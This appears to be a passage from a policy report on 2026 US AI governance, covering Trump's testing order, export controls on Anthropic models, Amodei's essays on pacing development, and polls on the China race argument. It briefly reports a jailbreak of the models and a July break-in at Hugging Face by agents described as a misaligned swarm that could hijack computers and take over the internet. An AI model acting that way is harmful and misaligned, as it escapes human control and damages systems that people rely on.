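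The tests were already voluntary in the draft that Trump cancelled, so the race argument doesn't explain why they stayed voluntary. Just Security argues that he couldn't lawfully have made developers get a permit unless Congress had given him that power. The argument also didn't keep the government out of testing. Writing before Trump signed, Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that the real objection was to the government having any settled role in testing, but the signed order gives the NSA and the Treasury such a role. The government was apparently preparing for the work even while the order was on hold. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department's testing center was reportedly forming a task force for classified evaluations. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) concluded that the order rules out an "FDA for AI", a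 regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but also sets up much of what compulsory oversight would need.

Party politics probably helped to revive the order. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in the president's movement had asked him to make testing mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the models' risks seriously and wanted the order signed. Trump's poll numbers were also falling. With Trump under this pressure, the race argument delayed the order by less than two weeks.

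China's stricter rules also make it hard to believe that optional tests would have ended America's lead. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) explains that Chinese developers must test a model on thousands of sensitive questions before releasing it to the public, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval when the rules were new. China largely caught up anyway, though Sheehan credits its researchers and engineers rather than its regulators.

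### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was roughly what the order's opponents had feared. Anthropic now needed a license to let any foreign national use the models anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

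The government had heard about a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. Applying the same standard to every company, it said, would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it agreed that officials should have the power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

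The controls rested legally in part on a rule meant to keep American technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) said the worry had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but called it unprecedented to use that rule against every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

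On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and four days later he withdrew the export controls entirely. Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick described the review as support for American leadership in AI.

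The rivalry with China was a reason not to ask companies for a voluntary test in May, but in June it helped to justify a compulsory license. These positions don't contradict each other, because someone can want America to build the best AI quickly and also want to keep it away from Chinese spies. But the controls interfered with American AI far more than the cancelled order would have. They took away models that people were already using, and for most customers the interruption lasted about 19 days. The promise in Executive Order 14409 not to authorize licensing did not help Anthropic, because it applied only to one section of that order and did not limit the Commerce Department's other powers.

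Distrust of Anthropic may explain part of this. In October 2025 Sacks had accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", the law firm Jones Walker recalled, meaning that it exaggerated dangers to get rules that suited it. Anthropic had also been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over the safety limits it insisted on in government contracts, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to remove it from military work (Insurance Journal, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*, 2026). On the day that Lutnick eased the controls, another developer announced that it was limiting its new model to a few partners at the government's request, whereas Anthropic had been given an order. Still, the NSA went on working with Anthropic, and Lutnick backed down in less than three weeks, so the controls don't look like an attempt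 to ruin the company.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Anthropic had done a lot to promote its own version of the race argument. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that the Biden administration hadn't acted fast enough to extend America's lead, and that access to advanced chips was the most important thing the United States could control. Anthropic also published two scenarios for 2028, whose summary opens with the claim that democracies must lead in AI.

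On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, which might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

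He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check that everyone complies.

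Amodei wrote in an essay that building AI too fast is "reckless", but also that not building it "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The essay contains both the charge of recklessness and the industry's favorite answer to it. To address both, he proposed that American companies slow down together, so that none lost ground to another, while the government made it harder for China to catch up. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centers abroad, and to act against distillation by Chinese companies.

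Amodei claimed that companies could slow down in this way without losing the American lead, but his own figures make that doubtful. He wanted to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, but he has also put the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies took an extra year and Chinese companies carried on as before, the lead would be gone. The plan works only if Chinese companies slow down too. Tighter chip controls might slow them, and so might slower progress in American models, which would leave Chinese companies less to copy through distillation. Nobody knows how large either effect would be. The day after publishing the essay, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

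Others in the industry had similar worries. Employees of frontier AI companies have written an open letter on pacing the frontier. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to the letter and discusses OpenAI's own wish to pace development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who head two of Anthropic's main competitors, also echoed Amodei's call, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Four months earlier, Musk had reportedly helped stop a voluntary testing program.

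### Washington and Beijing respond

Three days after the essay appeared, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. But Amodei hadn't proposed a moratorium, and had written that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. Johnson was rejecting a proposal that was easier to dismiss than Amodei's, though a critic could reasonably suspect that a slowdown long enough to matter would shrink the American lead about as much as a moratorium.

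Bessent said that AI labs should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. This was closer to Amodei's position than Johnson's reply. Bessent had favored the testing order in the spring, so an official can evidently make the race argument and still want some oversight. But he didn't endorse slowing down.

According to Stan, China's commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony". A foreign ministry spokesperson warned against fear-mongering and called for cooperation. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst quoted by Qi, said the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while trying to slow it down with chip restrictions.

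Xiang's complaint describes the essay fairly, but the two aims can coexist. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles while the West restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. The bigger problem is China's incentive to agree. If the chip controls stay in place whatever China does, an agreement to slow down would preserve an American lead, and China's leaders would accept that only if they were sufficiently afraid of losing control over AI.

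Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). But during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which Amodei later applauded. The channel doesn't oblige anyone to slow AI development, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported a week later that Trump had turned down appeals for closer cooperation.

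The White House's main response to the summer's safety failures was a voluntary agreement. On September 29 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", though Kanchwala (2026) explained in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves", which is close to what Johnson had suggested two weeks earlier. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

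The accord calls for outside evaluators, as Amodei's first step did. That isn't necessarily because he persuaded anyone, since the Hugging Face attack had given the White House its own reason to appear to be acting. The accord refers vaguely to possible future laws but leaves out the slowdown, the main point of his essay.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve its models' security and alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026,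 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The delay could hurt Anthropic commercially, but it does little for anyone else's safety if competitors keep going. Amodei also proposed a federal law requiring risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development, but Congress hasn't passed one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still used the race argument against going any further. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that it is wrong to reject a pause. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of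 slower progress, far more than the American lead could cover, so the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. If China refused, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. His plan relies less on the lead than Amodei's does, but much more on Chinese leaders seeing an American pause as a sign of seriousness instead of an opportunity.

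### Whether the companies could take the argument back

A company can stop using the race argument, but getting officials to stop is much harder. In 2025 OpenAI warned Newsom that state rules would help Chinese companies. By May 2026 it supported Trump's testing order and, according to Semafor, was pushing for regulation in the states with the White House's permission. Johnson and Bessent, however, both invoked China within days of hearing from Amodei, even though the leaders of OpenAI and xAI had said similar things.

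Amodei's case is an imperfect test, however, because he withdrew only part of the argument. He still believes that China could catch up and that it would be disastrous if an authoritarian state got the most powerful AI first. He denies only that this requires American companies to go as fast as possible. Officials who understood and accepted everything he says about China, but worried less about losing control of AI, could reasonably use Anthropic's own argument to conclude that his slowdown is too risky.

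Officials also had other people to listen to. Sacks kept arguing for speed. Fortune (2026) reported that he sees the race with China as potentially existential and thinks any federal regulation would harm American innovation and business. Companies that sell chips have little to gain from a slowdown, whatever the companies that train models decide. Officials may also have believed in the race before any company told them about it, since China's ambitions are real.

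Investors' interests are a plausible part of the explanation, but they could favor either speed or caution. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Musk and Zuckerberg have spent heavily on models they want to release quickly. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in its leaked prospectus it described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A reputation for caution might help such a company, and limits on the whole industry would help whichever company was ahead when they took effect. That supports Ma's cynical reading. But Anthropic delayed its own training without waiting for others to do the same, which a company interested only in its share price probably wouldn't have done just before a sale. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", although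 the company was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Distrust of Anthropic gave officials another reason to ignore Amodei. Basu calls him a "MAGA bogeyman", and a proposal to slow down was bound to sound worse to Trump's supporters when it came from a company the Pentagon had been trying to get rid of. But distrust of Anthropic can't explain why Altman and Musk didn't do any better, or the cancellation in May, when the order came from Trump's own officials.

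The administration's preference for deals over rules fits the year's decisions better than fear of losing to China does. Just Security argues that Trump's officials like to govern by discretion and alliances with powerful companies. The accord rests on such an alliance, and in the letter to Anthropic, officials used their discretion against a company out of favor. Trump cancelled an order that would have set up a regular process, then signed it once the time it required was reduced, and officials still choose the models and partners. If keeping the lead had been the main concern, it is hard to see why the government forced two of America's best models offline over a jailbreak that other models may not have needed. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher quoted by Stan, observed that once people say AI will decide national security and the future of civilization, an AI company stops being an ordinary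 technology company and becomes "strategic infrastructure". Governments usually intervene in strategic infrastructure, including when its owners were the ones who stressed its importance.

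## What voters do with the race argument in polls and experiments

When officials cited China in 2026 as a reason not to slow AI down, they had some public support, since most Americans want their country to lead in AI. But people can want that and still support a safety law that might cause America to lose the lead. People who tell a pollster they support the law might also turn against it after a month of advertisements about China. Polls are somewhat better at measuring what people want than what they would give up for it. Finding out whether an argument changes people's minds requires an experiment, and hardly anyone has run one on the race with China.

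### Wanting America to lead

In spring 2025 the research organization RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent chose 10, which meant "critical to U.S. national interest", and 72 percent chose at least 6. Also, 72 percent rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher. RAND concluded that Americans see AI as a competition the country must win. That conclusion is too strong, because a 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale, and 63 percent did not rate American leadership as critical.

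RAND also found that people who knew more about AI tools thought American leadership mattered more, but weren't more worried about China leading. It infers that many people want America to lead because they see opportunities in AI, while their worries about China come from their general view of the country. If so, many people who agree that America should win the race aren't thinking mainly about the danger of losing it.

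Other polls seem to disagree about how many people want the United States to lead in AI, mostly because pollsters count different answers. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader. Another 34 percent thought it somewhat important, bringing the total to 77 percent. That is close to the 79 percent in a 2025 Gallup survey who thought it important to have more advanced AI than other countries, as Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Answers differed greatly by age and party. In the Pew survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over considered leading at least very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30, as did 54 percent of Republicans, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

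Pew also asked which country was ahead. Three times as many people named China (36 percent) as the United States (12 percent), although the best American models were some months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Another 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. The belief isn't new. In a 2018 survey described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 52 percent of people asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States did the same. (GovAI was then a research center at the University of Oxford.)

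Trump argues that America mustn't throw away its lead, but most voters don't believe it is ahead. That could help or hurt him, because people who think China is already winning may want to hurry, or may see less to lose by being careful.

Leading China also looks less important when pollsters list it beside other goals. In a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) lists six goals from the survey, and competing with China came last. A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers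 and others, put the goals in the same order. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported more support for guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that America should lead China in technology. The coalition wants both guardrails and copyright protection, so its poll would be weak evidence alone, but the AP poll had no such sponsor. People in both polls could support one goal without giving up another.

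An industry group can get a more useful headline by asking only about China. In November 2025 TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, commissioned a survey of 1,978 registered voters. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reported that 69 percent would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. A voter could be very concerned about that and still support California's safety law.

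### Giving up the lead for safety

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter AI regulation even when it was described as potentially giving up America's lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats and independents, but more of them wanted it than opposed it. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when most of the 2,299 voters it surveyed preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. Most of those voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

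Voters in two more conservative states, Iowa and Ohio, gave a similar answer shortly before the midterm elections. Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio between October 19 and 22. In *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that 67 percent in each state wanted the country to pass "reasonable" safety measures even if it wasn't always first in the global AI race. In Iowa, 24 percent preferred to put innovation first with fewer rules, as did 26 percent in Ohio. Republicans chose safety by 50 to 39 percent in Iowa and 56 to 38 percent in Ohio.

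The wording makes that choice easy, since hardly anyone opposes reasonable measures and not always being first is a small sacrifice compared with letting China win. Inquire's memo doesn't disclose who paid for the poll either. But a Republican firm had little reason of its own to exaggerate Republicans' support for regulation, and the poll also asked about specific rules. In Iowa, 85 percent supported government safety testing before release and 94 percent supported keeping the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands. In Ohio, the figures were 87 and 93 percent. Most of these voters evidently saw no conflict between guarding against foreign enemies and supervising American companies.

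The race argument did much better in the Politico Poll of September 2026. Sixty-three percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first. Many people therefore accepted the most serious part of the charge against AI companies and still didn't want them to slow down. If the race argument blunts the charge, we would expect this pattern, in which people still believe in the danger but are less willing to support a slowdown. But the poll can't show that the race argument was responsible, because some of these people might have opposed a slowdown anyway, for the sake of jobs or medical research.

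Polls like these also ask voters to assume that safety means losing America's lead. A law like California's SB 53 probably slows companies very little, so someone who would never give up the lead could consistently support it. Forced choices may therefore understate support for rules that cause little delay. They are more informative about measures that would slow companies a lot, such as a long pause.

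### How wording reverses the result

Two surveys about a year apart show how much the answers depend on the question. In 2024 the consultancy Public First asked Americans whether the country should stay at the technological frontier by developing AI rapidly, or develop it responsibly, even if that meant going more slowly and "letting other countries like China take the lead". Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) reported in *What does the public think about AI?* that 43 percent chose rapid development and 35 percent chose responsible development. The rest didn't know.

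In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded to keep America ahead in technology, so its sponsorship can't explain the support for rules.

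A newspaper could have reported from the first result that Americans prefer the lead to caution, and from the second that they prefer caution to speed. Public First mentioned only a downside of caution, that China could get ahead. Gallup mentioned a downside of each option and left out China. Gallup also asked about maintaining rules, which suggests that someone wants to remove existing protections, although there were very few federal rules on AI safety. A fairer question would ask people to choose between keeping safety rules even if China takes the lead, and keeping the lead even if it means weaker safety rules.

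Changing opinion may explain part of the difference between the two surveys, but not all of it. On September 15 and 16, 2026, the same week that Politico published its poll, a survey asked 1,007 likely voters whether they prioritized safety or innovation on AI, without mentioning China or any cost. According to *Trump and AI* (2026), 76 percent said safety and 12 percent said innovation. Even among Republicans, 73 percent said safety and 18 percent said innovation. Offering a middle option also changes the answer. In 2024, the year of Public First's survey, the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, told TIME that people overwhelmingly wanted AI development with guardrails when its poll offered that as a third option.

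| Survey | What the question said caution might cost | Chose caution or rules | Chose speed, innovation or the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Nothing | 76% | 12% |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall), 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Inquire (Stanciuc), October 2026 | Not always being first | 67% in both states | 24% in Iowa, 26% in Ohio |
| Change Research (Swartz), April 2026 | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority | A minority |
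| Public First (Dupont and colleagues), 2024 | Slowing down and letting countries like China lead | 35% | 43% |

Support for caution tends to fall as its stated drawbacks grow, but mentioning China doesn't by itself produce a majority for speed. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that only 2 in 10 voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll chose advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China over a careful approach. One possible explanation is that the question described a gain ("staying ahead") rather than a loss ("letting China take the lead"), a difference that also changed people's choices in Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment. Another is that the question also gave people a reason for caution by mentioning risks to the United States.

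Change Research found that a majority supported stricter rules even if they meant losing the lead over China, so questions about China don't always produce the result Public First got. Americans may have become more worried about AI after 2024, or "stricter rules" may sound like less of a sacrifice than "slowing down". The two polls differ in both date and wording, so we can't tell from them which mattered more.

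The comments Public First collected show that people who share a worry about foreign rivals can reach opposite conclusions. A Republican man aged 55 to 64, who wanted America to stay at the frontier, wrote that "other countries will have no limits". Another Republican man in the same age group also saw China as a threat, but wrote that "we can deal with China better than the threat of AI amok".

### Changing minds by talking about China

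The most direct sign that the race argument persuades people comes from America's New Majority Project, a polling project associated with Newt Gingrich, the former Republican speaker of the House. In a survey it published by mid-2024, 66 percent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. When the same people answered again after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50 percent preferred limits and 33 percent preferred allowing rapid development. Limits still had more support, but their lead had fallen from 47 points to 17.

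That is a large change for a few sentences about China. It probably overstates the argument's effect, because the survey had no control group that answered twice without thinking about China in between. Some people change their answers whenever a pollster repeats a question, and others can guess which answer the pollster wants. Respondents also didn't hear the other side's case, and nobody asked them again a month later. The survey is reasonable evidence that the argument can reduce support for restrictions for a few minutes when nobody rebuts it.

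People who hear both sides may find an industry argument convincing and still want the rules. In August 2025, the University of Maryland presented 1,202 adults with arguments for and against requiring AI programs to pass safety and bias tests before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. Sixty percent found it convincing that so much caution would hurt innovation, and 64 percent that companies could deal with the risks faster than the government. But 84 percent found it convincing that AI companies are "often reckless in their pursuit of profit" and cut corners on safety testing. After considering the arguments, 79 percent favored the tests, including 84 percent of Republicans. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full text of every argument.

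The case against testing in that survey didn't mention China, but a similar argument came up over a proposed treaty to ban weapons that choose by themselves when to fire. The case against the treaty, which included the point that countries outside it would gain an advantage, convinced 60 percent of respondents, while the case for the ban convinced 81 percent. The survey didn't ask for opinions before presenting the arguments, so it can't show how much any of them changed people's minds. But majorities found both sides convincing, so a company whose poll finds that most voters are convinced by its argument may still be losing the debate.

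GovAI's 2018 survey included an early randomized test of the race argument. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with America and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, propaganda and other uses. Some participants then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random:

- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
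- The risk article warned that an arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then gave an opinion on two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard at cooperating with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

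On average, people weakly agreed with both opinions, and many saw no contradiction between them. Only the risk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist article, the closest to the race argument, did little to change either opinion.

The experiment's design made it hard for the race argument to succeed. Even the people who didn't read the nationalist article had just read about an arms race with China, so the experiment measured only what a second message added to the first. The policies were also about weapons and diplomacy, not safety rules for companies, and the survey took place more than four years before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

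The effect of the risk article also deserves some caution. Three articles and two policies make six comparisons. If these were independent and each used the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time. Hawking's article had no clear effect, which is odd because it gave the same warning about war.

No newer randomized test seems to isolate the race argument. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, came fairly close. They showed almost 6,200 Americans anonymous quotations from public figures, including one in which David Sacks urged the country to "do everything we can to help our companies win" and get rid of red tape. Thirty-five percent agreed and 21 percent disagreed, so many people had no strong opinion. For a quotation from Sam Altman about AI speeding up science, 38 percent agreed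 and 18 percent disagreed. For one from Marc Andreessen calling AI a moral obligation, 32 percent agreed and 31 percent disagreed. But Toscano and Stone randomized only the order of the quotations, and the passage from Sacks didn't mention China. The results show which statements people like, but not whether reading them changed anyone's opinion.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which they randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Voters favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the six states that Toscano and Stone studied most closely, five of them Republican, Trump's voters were less favorable than Republicans elsewhere to candidates who would limit state AI laws. The institute behind the study campaigns against such limits, and Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor at predicting their own votes. None of the candidates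 gave China as a reason for their position, so the experiment doesn't show how voters respond to that argument.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, asking people to judge hypothetical policies whose features varied at random. The experiment can show which kinds of AI regulation people prefer, but not how they respond when told that regulation helps a rival. People in all seven countries supported regulating AI, and support was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The Chinese responses offer no support for the idea that only Americans want limits, though Chinese citizens don't choose their government's policy and may be careful about what they tell a survey.

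A good test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could ask randomly chosen groups about the same safety law. One group would first read that the law would help China, another would read that claim and a reply to it, and a third would read neither. Asking everyone again a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasted. Companies and political campaigns may well have run such tests privately.

### Popular rules and few laws

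According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent thought it had done too much. Yet Congress hadn't passed a general law on AI safety. The race argument may be part of the reason, but politicians can ignore most voters without persuading them of anything.

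Many voters who fear AI care more about other issues. *The Argument* magazine surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues, Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. At almost the same time, a Fox News poll described by Balara (2026) found that 77 percent considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. These results are compatible because people often call a problem urgent when asked about it alone, but then vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

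Attention may have grown after the break-in at Hugging Face, though most participants in one set of focus groups that August hadn't heard of it (Engagious, *AI message testing August 2026*). By the fall, candidates were campaigning on AI.

Americans also have no clear preference about who should make the rules. In a Gallup survey, 97 percent wanted AI safety to be subject to rules. When asked who should write them, 54 percent chose the government and 53 percent chose companies working together, and people could choose both. In the Fox poll, slightly more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry than to the federal government. A politician can therefore point to a voluntary agreement, such as the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and claim to have given voters some of what they asked for. The 72 percent of Gallup's respondents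 who wanted independent experts to do the testing are harder to satisfy with a promise.

Party loyalty seems to affect what people want done about AI more than whether they worry about it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of people said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In the AP poll, 54 percent of Republicans said it was developing too fast. But when CBS News asked in mid-September what AI companies should do, only 41 percent of Republicans said they should slow down or stop, compared with 68 percent of Democrats. A few days earlier, Trump had rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

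Republicans may have followed Trump, or they may have been only mildly worried and seen no need to act. The CBS question also offered the option of keeping the current pace, an easy choice for anyone unsure. The gap between the parties seems to have grown during the year because Democrats became more concerned while Republicans' views held steady. In January, 54 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In the AP's September poll, the Republican figure was the same and the Democratic figure was 76 percent. The questions differ slightly, so this is only weak evidence that Democrats were reacting against Trump more than Republicans were following him.

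*Trump and AI* found that 77 percent of Republican voters approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI and 42 percent weren't sure. Party leaders could still persuade those unsure voters in either direction.

Neither party had much to gain from forcing the issue, because voters didn't clearly trust one more than the other on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In the October survey of Iowa, the parties tied at 43 percent, and in Ohio Republicans led by four points.

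AI companies, by contrast, have strong reasons to care about a single regulation and can reach the people who decide on it. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post addressed to the new president. According to Transformer, it read "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a plan for doing so. The following year, Trump cancelled his testing order just after speaking to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg. The people who want AI tested before release may number 200 million, but an ordinary survey respondent can't phone the president on the morning of a signing ceremony.

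## Promises of cures, growth and jobs before American voters

Besides invoking a race with China, AI company leaders promise voters cures for diseases, rapid growth and an abundance of nearly everything. They warn that too much caution would delay these benefits. Peabody made a similar argument when it promoted coal as a cure for energy poverty, but coal had already brought electricity to hundreds of millions of people. AI's largest benefits are still predictions, many of them made by the companies accused of recklessness.

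### Cures and abundance

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thought this could prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan. In his best case, poor countries' economies would grow by 20 percent a year. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CBS News in 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. In *Abundant Intelligence* (2025), Sam Altman speculated that data centers using 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, might be enough to work out a cure for cancer or to give every student on earth a tutor. If computing power stayed scarce, he wrote, people would have to choose between the two.

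Jobs are harder to include in this argument, because much of the promised growth would come from AI doing work that people are now paid to do. Amodei himself warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Optimists can fairly reply that new jobs appeared after earlier machines destroyed old ones, but that offers little reassurance to new accounting graduates who need work now.

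In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". By this reasoning, it is reckless to slow AI down.

### What a delay would cost

Andreessen has a point, because if AI is going to cure a disease, some people who die of it shortly beforehand would have lived had the cure come sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something if medicine doesn't improve drastically. He calculates that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe in return for that improvement. His calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. He also finds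 that it is often better to pause briefly after developers have a very capable system and before they fully deploy it.

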